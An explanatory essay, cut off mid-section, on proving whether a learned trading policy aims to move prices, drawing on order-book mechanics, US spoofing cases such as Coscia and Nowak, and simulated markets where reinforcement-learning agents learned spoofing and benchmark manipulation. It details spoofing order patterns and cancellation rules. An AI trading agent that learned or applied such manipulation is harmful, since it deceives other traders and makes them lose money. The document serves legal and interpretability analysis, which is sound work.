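# Establishing the purpose of a learned policy from behavioural and interpretability evidence

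## What it means for a trading policy to be aimed at moving a price

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which, under the US legal definition, a trader places an order to buy or sell while already intending to cancel it before it trades. Traders who spoof usually want to mislead others about supply and demand so that the price moves in their favour. Courts have convicted people of spoofing by inferring their purpose from order records, the design of their trading programs and testimony.

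Software now does much of the trading. By early 2010, automated systems accounted for more than half the volume in several major product groups at CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator (Scopino, 2016, *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*). When a programmer wrote the trading rules, a court can ask the programmer what they were for. Machine learning instead produces a learned policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and that no programmer wrote. A learned policy can place the same pattern of orders as a convicted spoofer, and the question is then what evidence could show that the policy is aimed at moving the price.

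### The order book

More than half of the world's markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order is a commitment to buy or sell up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. When an order arrives, the exchange's software checks for a waiting order on the opposite side at a compatible price. If it finds one, the two trade immediately at the waiting order's price, and the arriving order is called a market order. Otherwise, the arriving order is called a limit order and stays in the book until it trades or its owner cancels it. The highest resting buy price is the bid, and the lowest resting sell price is the ask. The gap between them is the spread, their midpoint is the mid price, and the smallest permitted price step is a tick.

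Gould and colleagues describe a small order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. A new sell order at $1.52 becomes the lowest offer, so the ask and the mid price both fall. A new sell order at $1.54 queues behind the existing offers and changes neither the bid nor the ask. A sell order that rests at or behind the current ask moves no quoted price by itself, however large it is, and any fall that follows must result from other traders' actions.

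### How a displayed order moves the price

Many other traders base their strategies on the supply and demand they see at each price, and their reactions are often automated and almost simultaneous, as Mark (2019) explains in *Spoofing and Layering*. A large sell order looks like supply, so buyers may lower their bids and sellers may undercut it.

A common measure of this pressure is queue imbalance, which is the quantity waiting at the bid minus the quantity waiting at the ask, divided by their sum. With 40 contracts on each side, it is zero. Adding 200 contracts at the ask changes it to (40 − 240)/280, or about −0.71. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) tested the measure on ten Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014. Knowing the imbalance improved predictions of the direction of the next price move by about 50–60% over a no-information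 baseline for stocks whose tick is large relative to their price, and by 10–30% for the others.

However, imbalance might predict the price without moving it, by reflecting where the price already is. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) compares one token's spot market with its futures market, where ticks are ten times finer, and finds a correlation of 0.94 between the spot imbalance and the position of the futures price inside the spot spread. Such a correlation could hold even if adding an order to the book did not move the price.

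A second measure counts the flow of orders instead of the queue. Barzykin, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact*, build on an earlier finding by Cont and colleagues that short-term changes in the mid price follow order flow imbalance:

OFI = (Lᵇ − Cᵇ + Mᵇ) − (Lˢ − Cˢ + Mˢ), and ΔS = β · OFI + ε

L stands for limit orders placed at the best prices, C for limit orders cancelled there and M for market orders, with b for buying and s for selling. ΔS is the change in the mid price, β is the change per unit of imbalance, and ε is everything else. If β is 0.01 ticks per contract, placing 200 contracts at the ask lowers the expected mid price by two ticks, and cancelling them raises it by two. These effects offset each other, so the only way to profit from the displayed orders is to trade between placing and cancelling them.

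*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) comes closer to testing what an added order does. Fabre and Challet trained a network on bitcoin and ether orders from the Coinbase exchange to predict price movements over the next second, then gave it the same market moments with and without a hypothetical extra order. Large sell orders near the best price pushed the predicted price down, and the effect grew with the order's size and shrank with its distance from the best price. These are a model's predictions from a small sample of moments, not responses to real orders. The paper also describes a trade-off for spoofers, since an order nearer the best price has more impact but is more likely to trade. Over four days of data, Fabre and Challet found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. That figure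 measures the capacity to spoof, based on an order's characteristics and the state of the market, and takes no account of what the order's owner wanted.

Honest orders also move prices. Barzykin and colleagues model a trader who only wants to sell an inventory through resting orders. The trader's own offers make the price drift down, and the best strategy balances that cost against the risk of not selling. The trader expects to push the price down but would prefer not to.

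### Reward, policy and deployer

Reinforcement learning is a way of producing a policy by trial and error. The policy takes in observations, such as the state of the book and the contracts it already holds, and returns an action: place an order, cancel one, or wait. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. During training the policy acts in a simulated or real market, and a reward, here the profit, scores the result. In one standard method each adjustment has the form

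θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ is the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) the probability it gives to action a in situation s, G the profit that followed, and α a small step size. Actions that came before high profit become more probable.

This formula has no term for the cause of a profit. If a policy happens to display a large sell order and then buys at a lower price after a fall, the update reinforces every step of the sequence, whether the order caused the fall or merely preceded it. Over many trials the coincidences average out, and sequences that do produce profit continue to be reinforced. Training can therefore select a behaviour for its effect on the price even though no line of code mentions that effect. Nobody has to supply a theory of how prices respond, either. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) points out that the method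 goes straight from a sample of data to a reward-maximising policy, without first fitting a market model. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trader trained only for profit came to spoof once it could place and cancel limit orders.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that a trained network need not value, or even represent, the reward that shaped it. If so, a policy trained on profit need not have profit as its goal. The argument is general and does not establish what any particular network computes. Some training methods do fit an explicit estimate of future reward alongside the policy, but even that estimate may encode only that displaying the order tends to be profitable, without separately representing the order's effect on the price.

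The reward, the policy and the deployer should therefore be treated separately. Developers choose the reward, so a reward given directly for price falls would be strong evidence of what the developers intended. The policy is the function that training produces. The deployer is the firm that connects the policy to a live market, and it may or may not have looked at test logs full of large cancelled orders. A firm that intends manipulation can deploy a policy that has no representation of price impact, and a firm acting in good faith can deploy one that plans its price moves.

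### One record, three explanations

Suppose a policy trading futures displays an order to sell 200 contracts. The price falls two ticks, and the policy then buys 10 contracts and cancels the sell order.

Buying 10 contracts two ticks cheaper saves 20 ticks. If another trader had bought all 200 contracts in the large order first, the policy would have lost 200 ticks for each tick the price then rose. Ignoring fees, and assuming a loss of one tick per contract whenever the large order trades, the manoeuvre is profitable on average as long as the chance of that order trading is below roughly one in ten. Profitability alone does not show that the pattern is purposeful, and at least three explanations fit the record.

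**Explanation A** is that the policy displays the large order because this is expected to push the price down, which would let the policy buy the 10 contracts at a lower price.

**Explanation B** is that the large order is an ordinary quote, withdrawn when conditions change. A market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread, might well offer 200 contracts and bid for 10 if it held too many. Once the price has dropped two ticks, the offer is too far away to trade soon, and cancelling it to quote lower is routine. Mark cites 2013 figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that under 5% of orders on stock exchanges traded and that about 40% of cancelled orders had lasted half a second or less. Barzykin and colleagues likewise treat a single resting sale as the usual outcome of a chain of quotes, cancellations and fresh quotes.

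**Explanation C** is that the sequence is a reflex that training reinforced. On this account, certain patterns in the book trigger the display, later patterns trigger the purchase and the cancellation, and the policy has no internal estimate of how the order affects the price. The fall in price still explains why the behaviour exists, because training would not have strengthened the sequence without it. Philosophers of biology call this kind of effect a selected effect. For example, moths have mottled wings because the wings hide them from birds, but a moth needs no idea of birds for this to be true.

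A single policy may also mix these, quoting honestly in busy markets and pushing the price in thin ones.

### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

The differences between A, B and C matter because criminal law grades states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American legislatures, has four grades. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A person acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk. Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and "with intent" means purposely.

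The Code is not the law of any market. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* presents it as an appeal to legislatures to replace older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. Its grades have still spread widely, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) ranks the culpability provisions as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. Federal trading offences have their own wording, and the guilty state of mind they require, called scienter, varies by offence.

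The honest seller in the model by Barzykin and colleagues may be practically certain that the offers will depress the price, without that being their purpose. Lawyers call this oblique intent, which means foreseeing an outcome as a nearly certain side effect. Direct intent means wanting the outcome, as an end or as a means to one. A spoofer has direct intent because the plan fails if the price stays where it was, whereas the honest seller would be pleased.

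Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent, so a plan to push the price only when the order book is thin still counts as having that purpose. The Code also excludes reflexes from voluntary acts, but not movements that come from a person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A human trader who spoofed out of long habit therefore could not rely on that exclusion. Explanation C resembles a habit at least as much as a reflex, although a person who forms a habit usually knows at first what it is for.

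The Code's definition of "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, but does not mention software. Its grades apply directly to developers and deployers, and only by analogy to a policy. For a policy, purpose means the outcome it selects an action to bring about, as distinct from outcomes it only foresees. This definition keeps the Code's distinction between purpose and knowledge but drops the word "conscious".

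### Two standards of proof

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, including the state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt, leaving no innocent explanation that a reasonable person would take seriously. In civil cases, the claim ordinarily needs only to be more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities or, in the US, the preponderance of the evidence. Scopino observes that many of the civil actions open to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, still require proof of a culpable mental state.

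A simple calculation shows how far apart the civil and criminal standards are, although courts do not calculate this way and have not agreed on a percentage for reasonable doubt. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely. A finding four times as probable under A as under either rival raises the probability of A to two thirds, which is enough for a civil claim but well short of enough for a criminal one. To raise it to 95%, the finding would have to be 38 times as probable under A. Now suppose instead that the evidence eliminates B but does not help distinguish A from C. Each then has a probability of one half, so A falls just short of even the civil standard.

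### Looking inside the network

Order records alone may support A and C equally, so methods for examining the network itself are of interest. A neural network turns observations into an action through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with full access to the network can record and change.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If, just before the 200-contract order goes out, a probe could recover how far the order would push the price, the network would contain information that A needs and C rules out, though the network might not be using that information.

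Ablation means removing or disabling part of a network to see which behaviour depends on it. Researchers might disable the part that seems to represent the price estimate and check whether the large orders stop.

Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. An investigator could record the policy's activations in a market where nobody reacts to displayed orders and patch them into a run where everybody does, to test whether they change the policy's decision to display an order.

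Steering adds a chosen direction to a policy's activations to shift its behaviour. If steering towards "this order will not move the price" ended the 200-contract displays and left the rest of the policy's quoting unchanged, neither B nor C would easily explain the change.

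## How courts have inferred purpose from trading records

American prosecutors and regulators have had to infer what a trader's sell order was for from records and testimony, because nobody can patch or steer a human brain to find out. Spoofing, fraud and price manipulation are separate offences, and each concerns an intent to do something different, so what they had to prove depended on the charge.

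### To cancel, to deceive, or to create an artificial price

Congress made spoofing a separate offence in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision covers conduct on a futures exchange that is spoofing, is "of the character of" spoofing, or is "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. It defines spoofing as placing an order with the "intent to cancel" it before it trades. This definition concerns only what traders intend to do with their own orders, and does not mention prices or deceit.

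The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the provision in civil cases. Its guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), requires a spoofer to act with "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness". Cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. A single order can break the rule, and a partial trade does not automatically excuse it. Some commenters had asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent as well, and one industry group argued that legitimate trading could otherwise be indistinguishable from spoofing. The CFTC refused, saying that the statute contains no such requirement. Its examples of spoofing include submitting or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system or to delay someone else's trades, either of which a trader could do without caring where the price went.

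Prosecutors have also charged spoofers with wire fraud, which covers schemes that use interstate communications, and commodities fraud, which covers schemes connected with commodity futures. Both require an intent to defraud. At the trial of John Pacilio and Edward Bases, two precious metals traders at Bank of America, the judge told the jury that this meant acting knowingly "with the intent to deceive or cheat" to gain money or cause someone a loss. In *United States v. John Pacilio*, Judge Brennan (2023) treated the deception as a half-truth, because placing an order implies an intention to trade while the spoofer privately intends to cancel. Both charges therefore require that the spoofer intended to make other people believe something false.

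Price manipulation is a third offence. The usual test has four parts: the accused was able to influence the price, an artificial price existed, the accused caused it, and the accused specifically intended to cause it. An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Attempted manipulation requires the same intent and a step towards carrying it out, but the attempt need not succeed. Since 2011 the CFTC has also had a broader rule, Regulation 180.1, which forbids manipulative devices and schemes to defraud and covers reckless as well as intentional conduct.

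| Charge | What the state of mind concerns | Minimum state of mind | Must an artificial price have resulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Cancelling the order before it trades | Intent | No |
| Wire or commodities fraud | Deceiving others for gain | Intent to defraud | No |
| Price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent | Yes |
| Regulation 180.1 | Using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud | Recklessness | No |

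The jury in Pacilio's case convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and commodities fraud but acquitted him of spoofing. Juries do not give reasons, so it is not known what the jurors thought was missing from the spoofing case.

### A program built to avoid trading

Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted under the spoofing provision. In 2011 he commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and traded with them for about ten weeks. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) described one cycle in copper futures. The program offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and placed sell orders totalling 184 contracts, at $3.2770 and then $3.2765. Once it had bought the five contracts, the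 program immediately cancelled the large orders.

The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts comes to $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated such cycles tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

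- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- part of a large order had traded
- the small order on the other side had traded completely.

Each rule could have an honest use on its own. The figures Mark cites show that fast cancellation is common. A market maker might withdraw after a partial trade for fear that a better-informed buyer had arrived, and brokers offer paired orders in which a trade in one cancels the other. The combination is harder to explain, because a market maker who has just bought five contracts has more to sell than before, so the purchase is an odd reason to withdraw an offer to sell. The time limit also cancelled any large order that the other two rules had left in place. Ripple concluded that the rules, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

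The small orders had no comparable safeguards. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia about the difference in a deposition, he replied that this was just how the program worked and that he had not given it much thought. At trial he added that the small orders carried less risk. He also gave an innocent explanation for the overall design, saying that he had watched the screen for a long time, noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and wanted a program that made lopsided markets.

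The trading statistics matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. According to one study in evidence, 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His order-to-trade ratio (the average size of his displayed orders divided by the average size of his trades) was 1,592%, while other traders' ratios ranged from 91% to 264%. On the Intercontinental Exchange, he accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude oil futures over two months.

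These figures are not equally good evidence of purpose. A trader's share of all cancellations depends on how many orders the trader places as well as on what the trader wants. A high order-to-trade ratio can come from anyone who displays large orders and trades in small amounts, including the market maker in explanation B, who offers 200 contracts and bids for 10.

The gap between the fill rates of Coscia's large and small orders is more informative because it compares orders from one trader, in the same market and over the same weeks. A quiet market cannot explain why only the large orders failed to trade. Their prices could explain it, since an order further from the best price is less likely to trade whatever the trader wants, but Coscia's large orders moved quickly towards the price of his small ones. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that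 traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

Coscia's lawyers objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his supposed intent from theirs. But a 98% cancellation rate means that up to 2% of orders could be filled, which is 25 times the rate for Coscia's large orders in Chicago. Judge Ripple relied instead on what the orders were designed to do. Stop-loss orders, which sell once the price reaches a certain level, and fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless they trade in full at once, are designed to trade under certain conditions, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid trading.

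The appeal judges had to decide whether any rational jury could have found the elements of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, not what they themselves thought Coscia had intended. They had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and leave the credibility of witnesses to the jury. Ripple held that a rational jury could easily have convicted Coscia, and noted that no single item of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. The ruling therefore sets no fill rate above which a trader is safe, and another jury could lawfully have acquitted on the same evidence.

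### Orders entered by hand

Coscia's cancellation rules were written down before he placed any order, whereas traders who work by hand leave no such document. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, precious metals traders at Deutsche Bank, argued that trading by hand made their cases different, because their orders had stayed on the market long enough for others to trade against them. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had also heard Coscia's case, rejected the argument in 2022. As Brennan recounts, the court had already rejected Coscia's argument that orders were honest merely because someone could have traded with them. A trader who leaves an order open to the market takes a risk, but may still have hoped that nobody would trade against it.

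Prosecutors made their fullest use of trading records against manual traders in the case of Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who worked on JPMorgan's precious metals desk in New York. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, upheld their convictions for spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation. The two men barely disputed that their trading resembled spoofing, but they did dispute its purpose.

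Kumar Venkataraman, a finance expert, analysed 100 trading episodes. Each paired an order that the prosecution called genuine (often an iceberg order, which displays only part of its size) with large visible orders on the opposite side. He calculated the percentage of contracts traded in each kind of order. The percentages were close to Coscia's.

| Trader | Small or "genuine" orders filled | Large or "spoof" orders filled | First rate divided by second |
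|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% | 445 |
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% | about 104 |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% | 440 |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% | 410 |

The rates should be compared with care because Coscia's count orders, while Smith's and Nowak's count contracts. Selecting episodes can also make the evidence circular, since a low fill rate follows automatically if analysts choose an episode partly because the trader cancelled the large order. Coscia's rates avoid this problem because his orders were grouped by size alone. In the JPMorgan case, the response to this problem was that the same pattern appeared in the defendants' broader trading. Venkataraman concluded that a trader who wanted the large orders to trade would have had no economically rational reason to keep using the strategy.

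Three former colleagues, who had admitted spoofing and cooperated with the authorities, then told the jury what the pattern was for. John Edmonds said that Smith and Nowak had taught him to spoof, and that Smith had explained the practice by saying that "size moves the market". Christian Trunz said that Nowak had coached him before a compliance review to remember that they had intended to trade every order. Corey Flaum called Smith's episodes "carbon copies" of his own. Edmonds also testified that he had heard Smith swear and complain that he was being hit when someone traded with one of the large orders, and Trunz said that he had once seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when this happened.

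Even with this evidence, the jury reported after a week of deliberation that it could not agree. The judge gave further instructions, and two days later the jury convicted both men on every substantive count but acquitted them of conspiracy. On appeal, they argued that the circumstantial evidence was equally consistent with innocence. Kirsch replied that a jury does not have to believe an innocent explanation merely because one exists, and called the obstacle facing such an appeal "nearly insurmountable".

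Pacilio's case raised the question of how far evidence of purpose from one period applies to another. Chat messages and emails from his time at Bank of America discussed orders "not intended to be executed" whose function was to push the price. There were no comparable messages for his later trading at Morgan Stanley, and his former colleague Harnaik Lakhan, the main cooperating witness, did not testify about Pacilio's intent in that period. Lakhan did testify that he saw Pacilio make exactly the same kinds of trade there. Brennan held that the jury could infer that Pacilio's intent had continued as well.

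Price movement mattered less in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, a civil case against Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading. According to the allegations set out by Judge St. Eve, Oystacher would place large orders at or near the best price, behind orders already waiting, at least doubling the visible quantity there. Other traders would join him. Within a second he would cancel his orders and "flip", sending an aggressive order the other way to trade with the people who had just joined. He did this with an exchange function that cancelled his own opposing orders within five milliseconds of the new order. The CFTC counted at least 5,207 suspect orders and 1,316 flips in five markets.

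A flip can be profitable without any change in the quoted price, as long as other people's orders arrive at that price. A trader may therefore intend to cancel orders and mislead others in order to attract counterparties rather than move the price. Using the cancellation function proves little by itself, because it also has the ordinary use of stopping traders from trading with themselves. The repeated switch from large buyer to seller within milliseconds still needs explaining. After an eight-day hearing in 2016, St. Eve denied the CFTC's request for an injunction but placed restrictions on the defendants. The hearing was not a trial, and to obtain the injunction the CFTC had to make an initial case that a violation had occurred and show that more were reasonably likely.

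### Intent at the moment of placement

Smith and Nowak also argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, whereas the evidence showed at most that they meant to cancel if the order on the other side traded. The trial judge had told the jury that the purpose to cancel must be unconditional, so the jury had already considered and rejected the point. Kirsch nevertheless explained why the word "unconditional" adds nothing. Courts measure intent at the moment a trader places the order, and someone who has a conditional intent to trade at that moment does not have an intent to cancel. A spoofer who waits for the genuine order to trade before cancelling is following a plan they already had when they placed the spoof order.

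To infer purpose, courts must distinguish between two plans that can produce the same sequence of orders. Suppose a trader displays an offer of 200 contracts and a bid for 10, the bid trades, and the trader cancels the offer. The trader may never have wanted to sell the 200 and may have used the bid's progress only to time the cancellation. Or the trader may have been content with either trade and withdrawn whichever order was left. When the bid does not trade, a trader with the first plan still cancels the offer, while a trader with the second leaves it in place.

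Coscia's programs had a time limit that cancelled the large orders within milliseconds, whether or not the small order had traded. This showed that he was not content for either order to trade. The JPMorgan figures support the same conclusion about Smith, though less directly. In the selected episodes, about a fifth of the contracts in his genuine orders did not trade, yet fewer than one in 500 of the contracts in his large orders did. If he had been content with either outcome, more of the large orders should have traded when the genuine ones did not.

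Kirsch also described the key question in spoofing cases as whether the trader placed an order with the intent to cancel it "in order to manipulate the market". This is narrower than the CFTC guidance, which requires only an intent to cancel. The difference had little practical effect in the cases that reached the Seventh Circuit, since the prosecution always argued that the traders intended to cancel because they wanted to shift the price. It would matter for a trader, or a policy, that placed and cancelled orders for some other reason, such as slowing down competitors.

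Intent at placement is hard to measure in a learned policy because many policies choose each action afresh from the current observation. When such a policy displays the 200-contract order, it has not yet chosen to cancel it and may not store a plan to do so. An observer with the policy's trading history could predict the cancellation with near certainty, but that would not show that the policy intended to cancel when it placed the order.

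One reply is that the policy's disposition to cancel already exists in its network when it places the order, much as Coscia's cancellation rules already existed in his code. But an honest market-making policy is also disposed to cancel in many circumstances. An investigator could distinguish the two by asking whether there are realistic circumstances in which the policy lets the large order trade. Trading records can help answer that for circumstances that have arisen, but they cannot establish whether the policy displayed the order for the effect it would have before being cancelled.

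### An acquittal, a deadlocked jury and bids meant to raise a price

In April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader. Prosecutors alleged that over more than five years he and his co-workers had placed large orders that they meant to cancel, opposite small orders that they wanted filled. A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018) reports that the spoofing and commodities fraud charges did not go to trial because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, which left only the conspiracy charge. To convict, the jury had to find that Flotron had agreed with others to commit the offence, so the acquittal does not establish that he meant his large orders to be filled.

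Flotron's acquittal is a warning about inferring purpose from trading records. The prosecution presented an analysis of his trades, and both alleged co-conspirators testified against him. The defence replied that the government had "cherry picked" the trades and that Flotron had lacked the necessary intent, an argument that A&O Shearman thinks the jury accepted. If an honest trader makes 100,000 sequences of orders and one in a thousand resembles spoofing by coincidence, an investigator can find 100 suspicious episodes. A reliable analysis therefore has to report how often the pattern occurred as a share of all the occasions on which it could have occurred.

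In 2019 Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer, was tried in Chicago over software his company had written for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function repeatedly changed the size of Sarao's orders by one contract, which kept them at the back of the queue at their price and made them less likely to trade. The judge dismissed the conspiracy charge, the jury could not agree on two charges of aiding and abetting spoofing, and prosecutors then dropped the case. Sarao's purpose was not in doubt, and the function plainly served it, but the jurors were divided over whether Thakkar shared that purpose. In Coscia's case, the programmer testified about what his client wanted, and prosecutors did not need to prove the programmer's own intentions.

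*CFTC v. Wilson*, a civil case from 2018, is the most instructive of the cases that failed, because the defendants had intended to move a price. Donald Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held a position in an interest rate futures contract that hardly ever traded. The contract's settlement price determined how much money changed hands between holders. On days without trades, the exchange could calculate that price from the bids traders posted in a short period before the close. DRW repeatedly bid in that period, knowing that its bids would raise the settlement price and that it would gain as a result.

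Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury, found for DRW on every claim. DRW had analysed the contract and believed that it was worth more than its settlement price. Anyone could accept DRW's bids, and it wanted to buy at the prices it was offering. The CFTC had not proved that those prices were artificial, and a firm that believes it is moving a price towards the correct level does not intend to create an artificial one. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling That It Failed To ...* reports that the CFTC let the decision stand. Aitan Goelman, who was the CFTC's director of enforcement when the case went to trial, wrote in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* that DRW had admitted trying to move the price and had succeeded.

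Proving that a learned policy chooses certain orders because they will raise a price would establish a purpose in the sense used for explanation A. Under the decision, it would not prove manipulation, which also requires an artificial price and an intent to create one. It also would not prove spoofing if the policy's purpose was compatible with the orders being filled. DRW and Coscia both wanted to move prices. DRW would have benefited if someone had accepted its bids, whereas a trade in one of Coscia's large orders would have defeated the order's purpose.

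### The same records without the testimony

Prosecutors used people's statements in all of these criminal trials, though not all of the statements were reliable. Christopher Jordan, another former JPMorgan trader, swore in a 2010 deposition that he had never placed an order he did not intend to execute. In 2018 he told an FBI agent that he had tried to mislead the market by placing orders he intended to cancel. Cooperating witnesses also have reasons to please the prosecution. The trial judge in Pacilio's case excluded several messages in which Bases had told a colleague that his orders were real, partly because Bases wrote them long after the trades and had had time to misrepresent his thoughts. Statements still gave the juries a direct account of what the orders were for, which order records lack.

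Coscia's case would probably have survived best without the programmer's testimony and the deposition, because the jury would still have had the cancellation rules and statistics that matched them. A learned policy has no written rules of this kind, but an investigator could reconstruct something similar from its trading records. For instance, the investigator could measure how often the policy cancels the rest of a large order just after part of the order trades, and compare that with similar moments when nothing has traded. If the policy nearly always cancelled after a partial trade, and did so only for large orders, explanation B would be hard to maintain.

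That reconstruction would not distinguish A from C, as Coscia's own programs show. They followed fixed rules, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they calculated how far a large order would move the price. Coscia had noticed how other traders reacted to lopsided markets, and he commissioned programs to exploit the reaction. The programs resembled explanation C, and the purpose was Coscia's. Training on profit could reinforce the same three cancellation rules in a learned policy without anyone having had that purpose.

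The statistical case against Smith and Nowak worked by elimination. Venkataraman gave evidence that the pattern made no economic sense for someone who wanted the large orders to trade. If a human trader repeats this pattern several times a day for years, it is natural to conclude that the trader knows what the large orders do and places them for that reason, because people rarely acquire an elaborate and risky trading habit without knowing what it achieves. For a learned policy, the same elimination would leave both A and C possible. In Smith's case, testimony that he had said "size moves the market" resolved this ambiguity by showing that he understood the mechanism.

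Order records can reveal a reaction comparable to Smith's anger when his large orders traded, because decoys are eventually filled and the records show what the trader did next. A market maker who has sold 200 contracts at the asking price may treat the sale as ordinary business and keep quoting. A spoofer did not want the position and is likely to reverse it quickly, even at a loss. Such fills were rare in these cases, but a policy that trades continuously would produce a fair number. At a fill rate of 0.08%, 450,000 large orders would yield about 360 fills. If the policy consistently reversed these positions quickly, that would count against B but still be compatible with C, since training could also reinforce the reversal.

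The inference about Pacilio's later trading is harder to apply to a learned policy. A person who changes employer keeps the same memory and understanding, so the same trades probably have the same purpose. But a firm may retrain a policy on new data, or replace it with another network that has learned to place identical orders. Similar behaviour would then be weak evidence that both networks compute the same thing, so an investigator who had established the purpose of one would need to examine the other separately.

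In Oystacher's case, the timing of the orders would be evidence even without testimony. Five milliseconds is too short for a person to see a change in the market and reconsider, so the cancellation and the flip must have been parts of one decision. Software can receive new information and respond to it within that time, so speed does not support the same conclusion. To show that a policy had linked the two steps from the start, an investigator would have to find that it flips even when nothing relevant has changed since it placed the large orders.

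Wilson's defence would have been weaker without the human evidence. The remaining record would have contained repeated bids in the settlement period, a higher settlement price and a gain for the bidder. DRW's analysis of the contract's value supplied the innocent explanation. A learned policy that produced the same record could have a similar defence only if there were evidence beyond the bids that it estimates the contract's value and bids accordingly.

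## Simulated markets in which policies learned to move prices

In a simulated market, researchers choose the reward, the permitted actions and the way prices respond, so they know whether anyone wrote a decoy into the trading rules, which was uncertain in the court cases. If a policy trained there trades like Coscia's programs, training produced the behaviour. Researchers still do not know whether the policy chooses orders for their effect on the price, or how far the result depends on the market they built.

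In early models, policies had little to discover through training. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and pinging. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, a related 2016 paper defined the manipulative actions in advance, and training determined only when they were profitable. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, included some traders who ignore the order book and others who use it to predict prices. A displayed order can mislead only the second group. Later studies examined whether policies would learn to manipulate prices using ordinary actions.

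### Losing trades that pay elsewhere

A benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from market prices, that determines payments on contracts linked to it. A trader who loses $300 by overpaying for shares still gains $700 overall if the purchases raise a benchmark and add $1,000 to the value of a linked contract that the trader holds.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied this strategy in a simulated market and used deep reinforcement learning to generate one of the manipulators. The other traders followed simple rules called zero-intelligence strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly more from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market also fell, and anyone holding the opposite side of the benchmark contract would lose. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr, Rauterberg,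 Shearer and Wellman) builds on this work and proposes legal reforms.

Trades that lose money, like Smith's and Nowak's large orders, are informative because they make little sense in isolation. The losing trades show that training reinforced the behaviour because of the benchmark payoff, as both explanation A and explanation C would predict. Michigan Engineering's *Senate testimony AI risks to the financial sector* (2023) quotes Wellman as saying it is unclear how the law's intent requirements would apply to an algorithm that learns manipulation on its own.

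### Decoys made from ordinary orders

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a policy in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted price moves from the imbalance of the order book. The policy observed a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it held stock and whether selling would meet its profit target. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the market, sell its holding, cancel its open orders, refresh its bid or do nothing. The reward was realised profit, less a small charge for each message to the exchange.

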